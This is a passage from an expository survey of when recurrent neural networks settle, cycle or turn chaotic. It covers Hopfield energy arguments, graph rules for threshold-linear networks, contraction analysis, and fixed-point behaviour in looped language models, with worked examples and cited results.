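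This also gives a way to find the fixed points. Aracena and colleagues hold the k units at each combination of values in turn and update the rest. They proved that a network without positive loops either has no fixed point or reaches its only one within n steps, so each combination needs only a short run. They then check whether the held units would keep their values if released. The search takes time roughly proportional to 2ᵏ·n², which is practical for large networks if k is small.

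An example from Bridoux and colleagues shows what such counts leave open. It has three units:

- unit 1 turns on if units 1 and 3 are both off
- unit 2 turns on if unit 1 or unit 3 is on
- unit 3 turns on if units 2 and 3 are both on

Unit 3 lies on both positive loops, so the network has at most two fixed points. It has only one, with unit 1 off and the other two on. If all units update together, only two of the eight starting states lead there. From the other six, the network ends up alternating between a state with only unit 1 on and a state with only unit 2 on. So a network can have fewer fixed points than the limit allows, and even an exact list of them doesn't show that the network will reach one.

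Predicting more from the wiring soon becomes computationally hard. Bridoux and colleagues proved that it is possible to decide in polynomial time whether some choice of local rules, consistent with the given connections and signs, produces at least one fixed point. Deciding whether some choice produces at least two is NP-complete. Deciding whether some choice produces none is harder still if units may have any number of inputs, and provably has no polynomial-time method. Deciding whether a given Boolean network has a fixed point is also NP-complete, so the difficulty remains even when the exact rules are known.

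### An energy that only falls

The physicist John Hopfield found a condition on the weights that guarantees settling however many loops there are. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, studied threshold units that update one at a time, in random order. The condition is symmetry: the weight from unit j to unit i equals the weight from i to j, and no unit has a connection to itself. If V_i is the value of unit i (0 or 1) and U_i its switching level, the energy of a state is

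E = −Σ w_ij·V_i·V_j + Σ U_i·V_i

The first sum runs over all pairs of units, counting each pair once, and the second runs over all units. The name comes from physics, where the same formula describes interacting magnets.

Suppose unit i updates and its value changes by ΔV_i, which is +1 if it switches on and −1 if it switches off. Only the terms that contain V_i change, so

ΔE = −ΔV_i·(S_i − U_i)

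where S_i is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs. The unit switches on only if S_i is above U_i, which makes both factors positive, and it switches off only if S_i is below U_i, which makes both negative. Their product is positive either way, so the energy falls. If S_i equals U_i, the unit stays as it is. The network therefore never returns to a state it has left, and since it has finitely many states, it must stop changing. The state where it stops is a fixed point.

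This argument requires the weights to be symmetric. Only a unit's incoming weights affect whether it switches, but the switch changes the other units' sums through its outgoing weights. If the two sets of weights differ, a switch can raise the energy.

Updating the units one at a time is also essential. For the two mutually inhibiting units of the first section, the energy is 0 at (0,0) and (1,1) and −1/2 at (1,0) and (0,1). From either higher-energy state, single updates lower the energy until the network reaches a fixed point, while simultaneous updates make it alternate between (0,0) and (1,1). Eric Goles and Jorge Olivos proved in 1980 that a symmetric threshold network that updates all its units together ends either at a fixed point or in a cycle of two states.

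The proof uses an energy that depends on two successive states, V(t−1) and V(t):

F(t) = −Σ w_ij·V_i(t)·V_j(t−1) + Σ U_i·(V_i(t) + V_i(t−1))

Here the first sum runs over all i and j. With symmetric weights, one more step changes F by

−Σ (V_i(t+1) − V_i(t−1))·(S_i(t) − U_i)

The new value V_i(t+1) is 1 when the second bracket is positive and 0 when it is negative, so no term in this sum can raise F. Leaving ties aside, F falls at every step unless V(t+1) equals V(t−1), which means the network has returned to its state from two steps earlier. F can't fall for ever, so the network must eventually make such a return.

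Symmetry guarantees settling, but networks without it may also settle. Hopfield ran 30-unit networks with independent random weights between −1 and 1 in each direction, again updating one unit at a time. They reached their long-term behaviour after each unit had updated about four times on average. Most runs ended at a fixed point, some alternated between two states, and some wandered irregularly among a small set of similar states. In one network, 50 random starts led to only two or three end states. Hopfield explained that with asymmetric weights, the change in energy has one part that is always negative and another that is random with an average of zero, so the energy still tends to fall. These networks were small, and the few runs with 100 units were only qualitatively similar. Random weights are also a special case, since it is easy to choose asymmetric weights that make a network cycle.

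The energy argument proves that a network will settle, but not where. Hopfield wanted to use the fixed points as memories, so that a network started from a damaged pattern would restore the original. To store a set of patterns, he set each weight w_ij to the number of patterns in which units i and j agree minus the number in which they differ. With five patterns in 30 units, about 85 percent of random starts ended at a stored pattern or its mirror image (every unit reversed). Another 5 percent ended very close to one, and 10 percent ended at fixed points with no obvious meaning. Storing too many patterns corrupts them. With 15 patterns in 100 units, about half of the stored patterns shifted to a fixed point with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended at quite different states.

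### Values that change gradually

Many models of brain circuits use units whose values change continuously instead of jumping at each step. A common rule is

rate of change of x_i = −x_i + f(w_i1·x_1 + w_i2·x_2 + … + b_i)

Each unit moves gradually towards the value the ordinary local rule would give it. The network has the same fixed points as the step-by-step version, but may reach them by a different route. In *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons*, Hopfield (1984) extended the memory model to such units.

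Michael Cohen and Stephen Grossberg had proved a more general theorem in 1983. It covers networks in which

rate of change of x_i = a_i(x_i)·[b_i(x_i) − Σ c_ij·d_j(x_j)]

The factor a_i is positive and sets the unit's speed, b_i describes what the unit would do alone, d_j is an increasing function that gives the output of unit j, and the weights c_ij are symmetric. Cohen and Grossberg found an energy function for all networks of this form. The energy falls at a rate equal to the sum, over all units, of a_i times the slope of d_i times the square of the expression in brackets. No term in that sum can be negative, and the sum is zero only where every bracket is zero, which is a fixed point. As long as the values stay bounded, the network can't cycle or behave chaotically, whatever the shapes of the functions.

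In the 1980s the mathematician Morris Hirsch proved a result that uses the signs of the loops instead of symmetry. Suppose every loop is positive and every unit can influence every other. We can then make all the connections positive by reversing the sign of certain units' values. After this change, a run that starts with higher values than another in every unit stays higher in every unit. Hirsch showed that if the values in such a network stay bounded, almost every starting state leads to fixed points. Cycles may exist, but only as exceptional runs that even a tiny disturbance would end.

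When units jump between on and off, a network with only positive loops may never settle. Three units in a ring, each copying the one before, form a positive loop. If only one starts on and all update together, the "on" travels round the ring for ever. Still, any Boolean network whose connections are all positive has a fixed point. This follows from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which *Number of fixed points and disjoint cycles in monotone Boolean networks* (2016) cites. Starting with every unit off leads to a fixed point. Units can then only switch on, so a network of n units settles within n steps.

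### How long settling takes

A guarantee that a network will settle is of little use if settling takes too long. The energy gives a first estimate of how long it takes. In a network of n threshold units with symmetric weights of −1, 0 or 1 and switching levels of 1/2 or −1/2, the highest and lowest energies differ by at most n²/2. Every switch lowers the energy by at least 1/2, so at most n² switches can occur. For 100 units that is 10,000 switches, which a computer can perform almost instantly.

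Large weights weaken this estimate, because each extra binary digit in the weights doubles the range of energies while the smallest possible drop stays the same. In 1988 Armin Haken and Michael Luby constructed symmetric networks that do settle this slowly. The number of switches in these networks grows exponentially with the number of units, even when the unit that lowers the energy most always switches next.

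Avoiding the long run by computing a fixed point some other way is probably hard too. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding any fixed point of a symmetric threshold network is PLS-complete. PLS is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because step-by-step improvement has to stop somewhere. A polynomial-time method for one PLS-complete problem would give one for the whole class, and nobody knows such a method. This is a weaker kind of hardness than NP-completeness, since a solution is guaranteed to exist and only finding it is difficult. Schäffer and Yannakakis also showed that some networks have starting states from which every order of updating takes exponentially many switches to settle.

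As with verification, these results concern the worst case. Hopfield's random networks settled after a few updates per unit, and the slow networks need carefully chosen weights that span a very wide range.

### Predicting activity from a graph

Without symmetry there is no general energy argument, but for some families of networks the wiring still determines a great deal. The mathematicians Curto and Morrison (2023), in *Graph Rules for Recurrent Neural Network Dynamics*, survey one such family, built from ReLU units whose values change gradually. Neuroscientists call these threshold-linear networks. The weights come from a directed graph, which is a set of units with arrows between some of them:

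- the weight from j to i is −1 + ε if there is an arrow from j to i
- it is −1 − δ if there is no arrow
- no unit has a connection to itself, and each receives the same constant input θ

The usual values are ε = 0.25, δ = 0.5 and θ = 1, which give weights of −0.75 with an arrow and −1.5 without. All units therefore inhibit one another, and an arrow only weakens the inhibition. The model represents excitatory brain cells against a background of strong general inhibition.

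Three units are enough to show the effect of the arrows. In a one-way ring, 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, each unit receives weights of −0.75 and −1.5. If all three have the same value x at a fixed point, then

x = 1 − 0.75x − 1.5x, so x = 1/3.25 ≈ 0.31

If every pair has arrows both ways, then x = 1 − 1.5x, so x = 0.4.

To find out whether the network stays near such a point, suppose the three values deviate from it by small amounts d₁, d₂ and d₃. A deviation shared equally by all three dies out quickly in both networks, so we can assume that the deviations add up to zero. With arrows both ways,

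rate of change of d₁ = −d₁ − 0.75(d₂ + d₃) = −0.25d₁

because d₂ + d₃ = −d₁. The same holds for the other units, so the deviations shrink at a rate of 0.25, halving about every 2.8 units of time, and the activity settles. In the ring,

rate of change of d₁ = −d₁ − 1.5d₂ − 0.75d₃ = 0.125d₁ + 0.375(d₃ − d₂)

The second term only passes the deviation round from unit to unit without changing its overall size. The first makes it grow at a rate of 0.125, so by the time it has gone round once, it is more than three times as large. The network can't settle there. The table adds a third case, with no arrows at all:

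| Arrows among the three units | Value of each unit when all are on | Growth rate of unequal deviations | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | +0.5 | one unit ends at 1, the others at 0 |
| One-way ring | 0.31 | +0.125, while rotating | the units peak in turn, again and again |
| Both ways between every pair | 0.4 | −0.25 | all three settle at 0.4 |

The networks in the first and last rows have symmetric weights, and Hahnloser, Seung and Slotine proved in 2003 that symmetric threshold-linear networks settle, much as Hopfield's do. The ring is asymmetric. Its only fixed point is the unstable one, and its total activity stays bounded, ending up between 0.67 and 1.33, so the activity of its units has to keep changing. Proving that the ring settles into a regular cycle is harder. According to Curto and Morrison, a proof appeared only in 2021, for a special family of ring networks.

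### Graph rules

Similar calculations lead to what Curto and Morrison call graph rules. These are theorems about which sets of units can be on together at a fixed point, and they hold for every permitted choice of ε, δ and θ, apart from rare degenerate values. Four of them give the flavour:

1. If no pair has arrows both ways and every unit has an outgoing arrow, the network has no stable fixed point.
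2. Suppose a group of units has arrows both ways between every pair. The network has a fixed point with exactly that group on if and only if no outside unit receives arrows from all of them. Such a fixed point is stable.
3. Suppose a group forms a one-way ring with no other arrows inside it. The network has a fixed point with exactly that group on if and only if no outside unit receives two or more arrows from it. Such a fixed point is unstable.
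4. The number of fixed points is always odd.

Adding a fourth unit to the group of three at 0.4 shows why the second rule holds. If the new unit receives arrows from all three, its input is 1 − 3 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.1. This is positive, so the unit switches on and the old fixed point disappears. If it receives only two arrows, its input is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it stays off and the fixed point remains.

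Curto, Geneson and Morrison (2018) prove the second and third rules in *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks*. From the theorem behind the fourth, they derive that a network of n units has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ stable fixed points. Under another rule, if the arrows form no loops and s units have no outgoing arrows, the network has 2ˢ − 1 fixed points. Robert's theorem, which gives a network without loops exactly one fixed point, doesn't apply here. Units without an arrow between them still inhibit each other, so the network has many loops even though the graph has none.

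Fixed points alone don't describe a network whose activity keeps changing, so Curto and Morrison also use core motifs. A core motif is a group of units that, taken by itself, has only one fixed point, at which all its units are on. The three-unit ring and the group with arrows both ways are both core motifs. Based on a regularity they have observed but not proved, Curto and Morrison expect that if a core motif's fixed point survives in the larger network, there will be a corresponding attractor, either the fixed point itself or a pattern of activity around it.

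They tested this on all 9,608 directed graphs with five units, and core motifs correctly predicted the attractors in 9,586 of them. Of the 22 failures, 19 had a core motif without an attractor and three had no core motif. The success rate of 99.8 percent somewhat overstates how well the method works, because in 8,555 of the graphs the prediction was simply that the network has only stable fixed points. The other 1,053 graphs were harder to predict, but even if all 22 failures were among them, the prediction would still have been right for 98 percent of them. A test on five-unit networks can't show that the regularity holds for large ones.

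Other features of the activity are hard to predict from the graph, even in small networks. *Predicting neural network dynamics via graphical analysis* (Morrison and Curto, 2018) compares two graphs whose units have matching numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows. One network always ends in the same cycle, while the other has two different cycles. In a seven-unit network from the 2023 survey, six units fire in a repeating sequence and unit 2 falls silent, although it has more incoming arrows than two of the units that keep firing. The graph fully determines that sequence, but nobody has found a rule that explains it.

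Larger networks may also take a long time to show which attractor they will reach. Curto and Morrison ran one random graph of 100 units from four starting states. Two runs ended in different cycles, and one still looked chaotic at time 500. The fourth also looked chaotic at first and seemed about to join one of the cycles around time 200, but it later settled abruptly at a fixed point with only three units on.

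### When the weights are free to vary

The graph rules hold for different values of ε and δ, but they assume that all weights with an arrow are equal and all weights without one are equal. Real connections vary much more. Curto, Langdon and Morrison (2019) drop this assumption in *Robust motifs of threshold-linear networks*. There, an arrow from j to i means only that the weight lies between −1 and 0, and no arrow means that it is below −1.

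In one of their examples, units 1, 2 and 3 form a ring with weights of −0.81 along the arrows, and units 1 and 2 also have arrows to a fourth unit. All weights without an arrow are −1.25. The ring's own fixed point has each of its three units at 1/3.06, or about 0.327. If the two weights into unit 4 are −0.999, that unit's input is

1 − 0.327 × (0.999 + 0.999 + 1.25) ≈ −0.06

so it stays off, and the network can either cycle round the ring or settle with only unit 4 on. If the same two weights are −0.9, the input becomes about +0.003. Unit 4 switches on, the ring's fixed point disappears, and every run ends with only unit 4 on. The graph is the same in both cases.

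Most graphs allow this kind of change. Curto, Langdon and Morrison worked out exactly which graphs determine the set of active units at every fixed point, whatever the weights. Only 71 of the 9,608 graphs with five units do this, and 722 of the roughly 1.5 million with six. Nearly all of them consist of a part without loops that feeds into one or two final units, and they have a single stable fixed point, so the networks that can be predicted with certainty from the graph alone mostly have simple behaviour.

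### A conjecture that failed at three units

In the networks that researchers had studied, stable fixed points seemed to have no superfluous units. If a network could rest with a certain group of units on, then no smaller group within it had a fixed point of its own. Curto, Geneson and Morrison conjectured in 2024 that this holds for every threshold-linear network. A year later, one of them found a counterexample with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5. Geneson (2025), in *Stable non-minimal fixed points of threshold-linear networks*, gives its weights, with a constant input of 1 to each unit:

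| | from unit 1 | from unit 2 | from unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to unit 1 | 0 | −6/5 | −4/5 |
| to unit 2 | −3/2 | 0 | −3/5 |
| to unit 3 | −1/3 | −3/2 | 0 |

If only unit 2 is on, it has the value 1. The inputs to units 1 and 3 are then 1 − 6/5 = −1/5 and 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, so both stay off and the state is stable. The network can also rest with all three units on, at 3/11, 5/11 and 5/22, which can be confirmed by substituting these values into the rules. This state is barely stable, since small deviations shrink at a rate of about 0.0015, compared with 0.25 for the three units with arrows both ways.

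Geneson proves that no such example exists with two units, and that small changes to the weights don't destroy this one. Larger networks can have arbitrarily long chains of stable states, where each state has on all the units that were on in the one before, plus more. So a stable state with a few units on doesn't rule out another with those units and several more on.

The counterexample doesn't affect the graph rules, because its weights take five different values instead of two. For networks with two values, a separate conjecture is that the only stable fixed points are those of the second rule, in which arrows run both ways between every pair of active units. Mathematicians have proved this for all graphs with up to four units, for graphs in which every arrow runs both ways and for graphs in which none does. In 2025 Geneson listed the general case as open. If the conjecture is true, the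 active units of one stable state can never all be active in a larger stable state of the same network.

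## Networks that forget their starting state

Even when a network always settles, predicting where it settles can require knowing its starting state. A Hopfield network with several fixed points, for example, reaches different ones from different starting states. Some recurrent networks end up behaving the same way from every starting state, as long as they receive the same inputs. A property called contraction guarantees this, and a short calculation with the weights is sometimes enough to prove that a network has it.

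### Two runs that keep getting closer

Suppose two copies of a network start in different states and receive the same inputs. The network is contracting if, under some measure of distance between states, each step leaves the copies at most c times as far apart as before, where c is a fixed number below 1. The same c and distance measure must work for every pair of states and every input.

Contraction is a stronger property than having a fixed point. The tent map with gain 2 has fixed points at 0 and 2/3, yet nearby runs separate. Contraction is also stronger than stability near a fixed point, which only means that runs that start near the point return to it. Each stored memory of a Hopfield network can be stable, but two copies of the network that start at different memories stay the same distance apart. A contracting network with a constant input has exactly one fixed point.

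The simplest test uses the recurrent weights, arranged in a table W. If x is the list of unit values and u contains the inputs and biases, the next state is f(Wx + u). Suppose f never has a slope steeper than 1, which is true of ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. Now run two copies from states x and y:

1. Their weighted sums differ by W(x − y), because u is the same for both and cancels.
2. The norm of W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any list of numbers. The sums therefore differ by at most ‖W‖ times the distance between x and y.
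3. A unit whose slope is at most 1 can't enlarge a difference, so the new states are no further apart than the sums.

One step therefore multiplies the distance by at most ‖W‖, and n steps multiply it by at most ‖W‖ⁿ. If ‖W‖ is below 1, the network contracts.

The tent map with gain 0.8 is easier still, because its graph has a slope of 0.8 or −0.8 everywhere. Each step shrinks the difference between two values to at most 0.8 times its size, so after 20 steps at most 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, of the starting difference is left.

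### Choosing how to measure distance

A network can contract even if ‖W‖ is above 1. Suppose unit 2 feeds unit 1 with a weight of 4, and unit 1 feeds unit 2 with a weight of 0.1. Then ‖W‖ is 4, and a difference of 0.1 in unit 2 can produce a difference of 0.4 in unit 1. But one step later, that produces a difference of at most 0.04 in unit 2.

A different measure of distance takes this into account. It is the larger of the difference in unit 1 and five times the difference in unit 2. If this distance is d, unit 1 differs by at most d and unit 2 by at most d/5. After one step, unit 1 differs by at most 0.8d and unit 2 by at most 0.1d, which counts as 0.5d. Each step therefore shrinks the distance to at most 0.8 times its previous value.

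Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine developed a general theory of this kind in 1998. Their rule for measuring distance, called a metric, can combine the values of several units and change from state to state. *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* gives the version for systems that move in steps. In this version, the table of the system's slopes at each state must have a norm below 1 once it is rewritten in terms of the chosen metric.

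The tent map needs a metric that combines units. Written in terms of its two units, the map is

next h₁ = ReLU(m(h₁ − 2h₂))

next h₂ = ReLU(m(h₁ − 2h₂) − 1/2)

At gain 0.8 the norm of the two-unit network's weight table is about 2.5, and rescaling the units separately can't bring it below 2.4. But both units depend only on the combination h₁ − 2h₂, so we can measure distance as the difference in this combination plus a tenth of the difference in h₂. If the combination differs by d, then after one step it differs by at most 0.8d, and so does h₂. The new distance is at most 0.8d + 0.08d = 0.88d, so the network contracts.

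According to *Shaping state and time-dependent convergence rates in non-linear control and observer design* (2010), a suitable metric exists whenever all runs of a system converge exponentially. If a search finds no metric for such a system, it has missed one. *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics* describes a computer search for metrics.

Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, study distances like the rescaled one above for networks whose values change continuously. Linear programs can find the best scaling for each unit, so the search is practical for large networks. A network that passes this kind of test still contracts if somebody removes connections or units, or replaces the unit function with one that has the same limits on its slope.

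### What contraction makes predictable

If a contracting network receives a repeating input, its state ends up repeating with the same period. More generally, each input sequence leads to a single long-run response. Anyone who knows the inputs can forecast the network by running a copy from any starting state, because the copy's error shrinks at every step.

This also means that only recent inputs matter. If c is 0.8 and no two states are more than 1 apart, the last 21 inputs determine the state to within 0.01. Unrolling the network for 21 steps therefore gives a feed-forward network that approximates it at every later time. With contraction, unrolling can answer questions about unlimited time up to a known error, which it can't do alone.

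Disturbances have a limited effect too. If each step adds an error of at most ε, a total error of d becomes at most cd + ε after the next step, so an error that starts at zero never exceeds ε/(1 − c). For the tent map with gain 0.8, this limit is 5ε, so rounding errors of one ten-millionth per step never add up to more than five ten-millionths.

Echo state networks rely on a slightly weaker property. These are recurrent networks whose recurrent weights stay at their random starting values while training adjusts only the output. *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* (2025) defines the echo state property, which requires the difference between runs from any two starting states to tend to zero for every bounded input sequence, though not necessarily by a fixed factor at each step. A single tanh unit that feeds itself with a weight of 1 has the property, but without input, runs from 0 and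 0.5 still differ by about 0.12 after 100 steps.

*Echo state networks are universal* (2018) proves that if ‖W‖ times the steepest slope of the unit function is below 1, the network has both the echo state property and fading memory, meaning that inputs matter less the older they are. It calls this condition "far from being sharp", for much the same reason that ‖W‖ < 1 misses many contracting networks.

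### Building large networks from contracting ones

Connecting two contracting networks can produce one that doesn't contract. Take two units whose values decay at a rate equal to the value itself. If each also receives twice the other's value, the sum of the two values grows instead of decaying. Now let one connection have a weight of 2 and the other a weight of −2. The differences d₁ and d₂ between two runs then follow

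rate of change of d₁ = −d₁ + 2d₂

rate of change of d₂ = −d₂ − 2d₁

The squared distance d₁² + d₂² changes at the rate −2d₁² + 4d₁d₂ − 2d₂² − 4d₁d₂. The d₁d₂ terms cancel, so the distance shrinks exactly as fast as it would without the connections. The same is true for weights of 2,000 and −2,000.

Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, extend this to feedback between whole networks. Let L_ij be the table of weights from network j to network i. If every network contracts in the ordinary distance, the whole does too as long as L_ij = −L_jiᵀ, where the T means that rows and columns change places. If each network i has its own metric, given by a table M_i, the condition becomes

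L_ij = B_ij − M_i⁻¹·B_jiᵀ·M_j

The tables B can contain any numbers, so training can adjust them without breaking the guarantee. One-way connections also preserve contraction, as *Neuronal networks and controlled symmetries, a generic framework* notes. Because the combined network contracts, it can itself become part of a larger one.

The feedback in this construction is linear. Opposite weights are less safe inside a network, where signals pass through nonlinear units. Kozachkov and colleagues show that if two units are connected by weights of c and −c, with c at least 2, no single constant metric can prove contraction for all the unit functions they allow. They also correct several earlier papers, which assumed that a network must be stable if its linear approximation at every state is stable. Such a network can still be unstable, because its linear approximation changes as its state changes.

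For their experiments they built a network from 16 modules of 32 ReLU units each. The weights within the modules were random and mostly zero, and training never changed them. It adjusted only the connections between modules and the input and output weights. The network read images one pixel at a time and classified them at the end. In one task the images were handwritten digits with their pixels in a fixed shuffled order, and in the other they were small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection:

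| Network | Parameters | Shuffled digits, best accuracy | Photographs, best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting modules | 130,000 | 96.94% | 65.72% |
| Lipschitz RNN (earlier stable design) | 134,000 | 96.3% | 64.2% |
| LSTM (no stability guarantee) | 68,000 | 92.7% | 59.7% |
| S4 (no stability guarantee) | 7.9 million | 98.7% | 91.13% |

These were the best results for any recurrent network with a stability guarantee, and repeated runs came close to them. When Kozachkov and colleagues removed the condition on the connections in a 24-module network, its accuracy on the shuffled digits fell from 96.7 to 47.0 percent. This shows that their design needs the condition, but it doesn't show that contraction improves accuracy in general. S4 did far better on the photographs, although it had 60 times as many parameters.

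Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, use a formula for the weights that gives a contracting network for any parameter values, so ordinary training methods can't break the guarantee. The class includes all stable linear systems and all previously known sets of contracting recurrent networks. The units can depend on one another within a single step, so finding their values means solving an equation. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the condition for contraction also ensures that this equation has a unique solution. Engineers have since used these networks for flight control, as in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025).

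### The price of forgetting

A contracting network forgets its past inputs as well as its starting state. If it reads a 784-pixel image of a digit one pixel at a time with c = 0.99, at most 0.04 percent of the first pixel's effect remains at the end. With c = 0.999, up to 46 percent can remain. Tasks that need a long memory therefore require c close to 1, where the guarantees become weak. No contracting network can store even one bit indefinitely, because that requires two states that stay apart under the same inputs.

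A network can also be stable because it ignores its input. If every weight is zero, all runs reach the same state after one step, but that state is useless. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) therefore sets two separate requirements: runs should converge to a fixed point, and that fixed point should depend on the input.

The second requirement is hard to meet if the input only sets the starting state, because contraction then erases the input. Labovich proves that for almost all choices of weights, the fixed points of such a network are isolated from one another, so the input can only select from a fixed list of them. Feeding the original input in again at every step solves this problem. In one of Labovich's experiments, small networks learned to compute running totals on 32-bit sequences and were tested on 512-bit sequences, and those that received the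 input only at the start scored 0 percent.

### Do looped language models reach fixed points?

Looped language models are an example of large networks on which nobody imposes contraction. Most language models are transformers, which pass each token (a word or part of a word) through a long stack of different layers. A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer passes it through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token. (Feeding a model's output back in as new text is a different loop, which the next section discusses.) The text doesn't change while the block repeats, so the model could settle at a fixed point that depends on the text.

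Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models for 128 loops on 256 mathematics problems. They treated the state after loop 128 as an approximate fixed point and measured how far each earlier state was from it. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops came close within a few loops, but Ouro kept drifting. Unlike Ouro, the three that settled receive the original input again at every loop. In untrained models, every design was unstable without this repeated input. Adding it stabilised most of them, but not the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation (steps that rescale the state to a standard size).

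Other measurements follow individual tokens. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, count a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2 percent per loop. In Huginn, tokens converge at different depths, and a token's depth has little to do with its position in the text. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured how much the predicted probabilities changed from one loop to the next in a small model. The average KL divergence fell from 0.39 at loop 2 to 0.0000085 at loop 16. Half the tokens had converged by about loop 6, while 10 percent were still changing at loop 8. Stopping each token once its prediction stabilised matched the quality of eight loops while using an average of 4.94 loops per token.

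Following single runs in this way can show that a model settles when run on the texts tested, but not that it contracts, which would require all starting states to lead to the same state.

How a model is trained strongly affects whether extra loops harm it. Logan trained one model with exactly four loops and another with a random number averaging four. At 16 loops, the first model's prediction error (loss) had risen from 1.97 to 2.50, while the second's was unchanged at 1.88. Huang and colleagues trained a model with five loops in the usual way and found that its perplexity, another measure of prediction error, rose by over 25 percent when it ran for 64. When training traced errors back through only the last two loops, the increase was at most 2 percent.

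### Why a stable linear part is not enough

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, looked for the cause of training runs in which the state grows without limit. They write one loop as

next h = A·h + B·e + R(h, e)

where h is the state, e is the original input and R contains the nonlinear layers. Without R, the long-run growth of differences depends on the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Differences die out if it is below 1. The runs that failed had learned a spectral radius of at least 1, and those that succeeded had stayed below it. Parcae's formula for A forces it to stay below 1, and the model trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, compared with one for the unconstrained design.

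Blayney and colleagues checked this by training small models in which a single number replaced A. When that number was 0.25, the models still worked well when run for far more loops than in training. When it was 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

But this condition leaves out R, so meeting it doesn't prove that the whole model settles. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained tiny looped transformers whose linear part had a spectral radius of 0.90. The networks had to decide whether a signal was positive or negative, and sometimes to remember the decision after the signal had gone. Ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights all reached perfect accuracy. In seven, each decision had its own fixed point, so those networks were not contracting. In one of the seven, a strong enough opposing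 signal made a fixed point unstable, and the state circled around it about once every 42 loops. Because all ten networks had the same design and accuracy, neither could be used to predict which one would behave this way.

Keeping the state bounded isn't enough either. Ouro normalises its state after every loop. In *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) removed this step from the trained model. At its trained depth of four loops, the larger Ouro model's accuracy on a task with two possible answers fell from 64 percent to zero, because it no longer gave either answer. Yet its state never grew to much more than twice its size after one loop. Small models trained without the step did at least as well as those trained with it, and did better at depths other than the trained one. The damage to Ouro therefore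 came from changing its loop after training.

### Oscillation and damping

Some looped models overshoot their fixed points. The tent map with gain 2 does this at 2/3, where its slope is −2. Each step sends a nearby value to the other side of 2/3 and twice as far away. Damping means moving only part of the way at each step:

next x = η·T(x) + (1 − η)·x

With η = 1/2, the slope at 2/3 becomes −1/2. A run from 0.7 goes to 0.65, 0.675 and 0.6625, converging to 2/3, as does every other run that doesn't start at 0. The fixed point at 0 still repels nearby points, because damping only reduces the slope there from 2 to 3/2. The damped map has the same fixed points as the original, but its runs converge, so they can't be used to predict the original's chaotic ones.

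*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses damping in FPRM, a looped transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. FPRM stops when its state has almost stopped changing, so harder puzzles can get more loops. Before each new loop, it multiplies the state by adjustable factors and adds the original input. Small enough factors would guarantee contraction, but too much contraction would limit what the model can compute, so training sets the factors. The learned factors can be too large to guarantee contraction, and the state oscillates on some inputs. When the state stops getting closer to a fixed point, the program strengthens the damping by reducing η. Movahedi and colleagues prove that, with a small enough η, runs that start near a fixed point converge to it if every eigenvalue of the linear approximation there has a real part below 1.

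Park and Rusch (2026) found in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* that one slow oscillation can delay the whole model. Suppose most of the state would, on its own, halve its distance from the fixed point every loop, getting a hundred times closer in seven loops. If it also receives a signal from a part that changes sign and shrinks by only 5 percent each loop, it needs about 90 loops. Park and Rusch removed the slow oscillation once from FPRM's state near a solution, then let the model continue normally. It settled earlier, by about as many loops as the linear approximation predicted, and gave the same answer.

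Suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilised made FPRM worse at its task, so the oscillation seems to contribute to finding the answer. Park and Rusch therefore designed QRR, a model whose state can keep rotating while everything else converges. It stores each token's state as complex numbers, and rotating all of them by the same angle doesn't affect the answer. QRR still oscillates in other ways, but no single slow oscillation delays the rest. It matched or beat recent models on Sudoku, mazes and a set of small visual puzzles.

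## Chaotic networks and how far ahead they can be forecast

An error in the starting state soon becomes negligible in a contracting network but grows in a chaotic one. A run is chaotic if it stays within bounds, never settles into a fixed point or a cycle, and separates exponentially, on average, from runs that start very close to it.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast runs separate. One step multiplies a small error by the slope of the map at the current value, so over many steps the slopes multiply. The exponent is the average of the natural logarithms of their sizes, which gives

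error after n steps ≈ e^(λn) × error at the start

The tent map with gain m has a slope of m or −m everywhere, so its exponent is ln m. With gain 0.8 the exponent is −0.22 and errors shrink. With gain 2 it is 0.69 and errors double at each step. A positive exponent alone doesn't make a run chaotic. With gain 2, a run that starts at exactly 0 stays there, even though its exponent is also 0.69.

### The forecast horizon

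Solving the formula for n gives the number of steps before the error reaches the largest size we are willing to accept:

n = ln(accepted error / starting error) / λ

| Start known to within | Steps until the error reaches 0.1, gain 1.5 | Steps until the error reaches 0.1, gain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 12 | 7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 29 | 17 |
| 10⁻¹² | 63 | 37 |

With gain 2, each further step of the forecast requires one more binary digit of the starting value, so measuring the start a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 steps.

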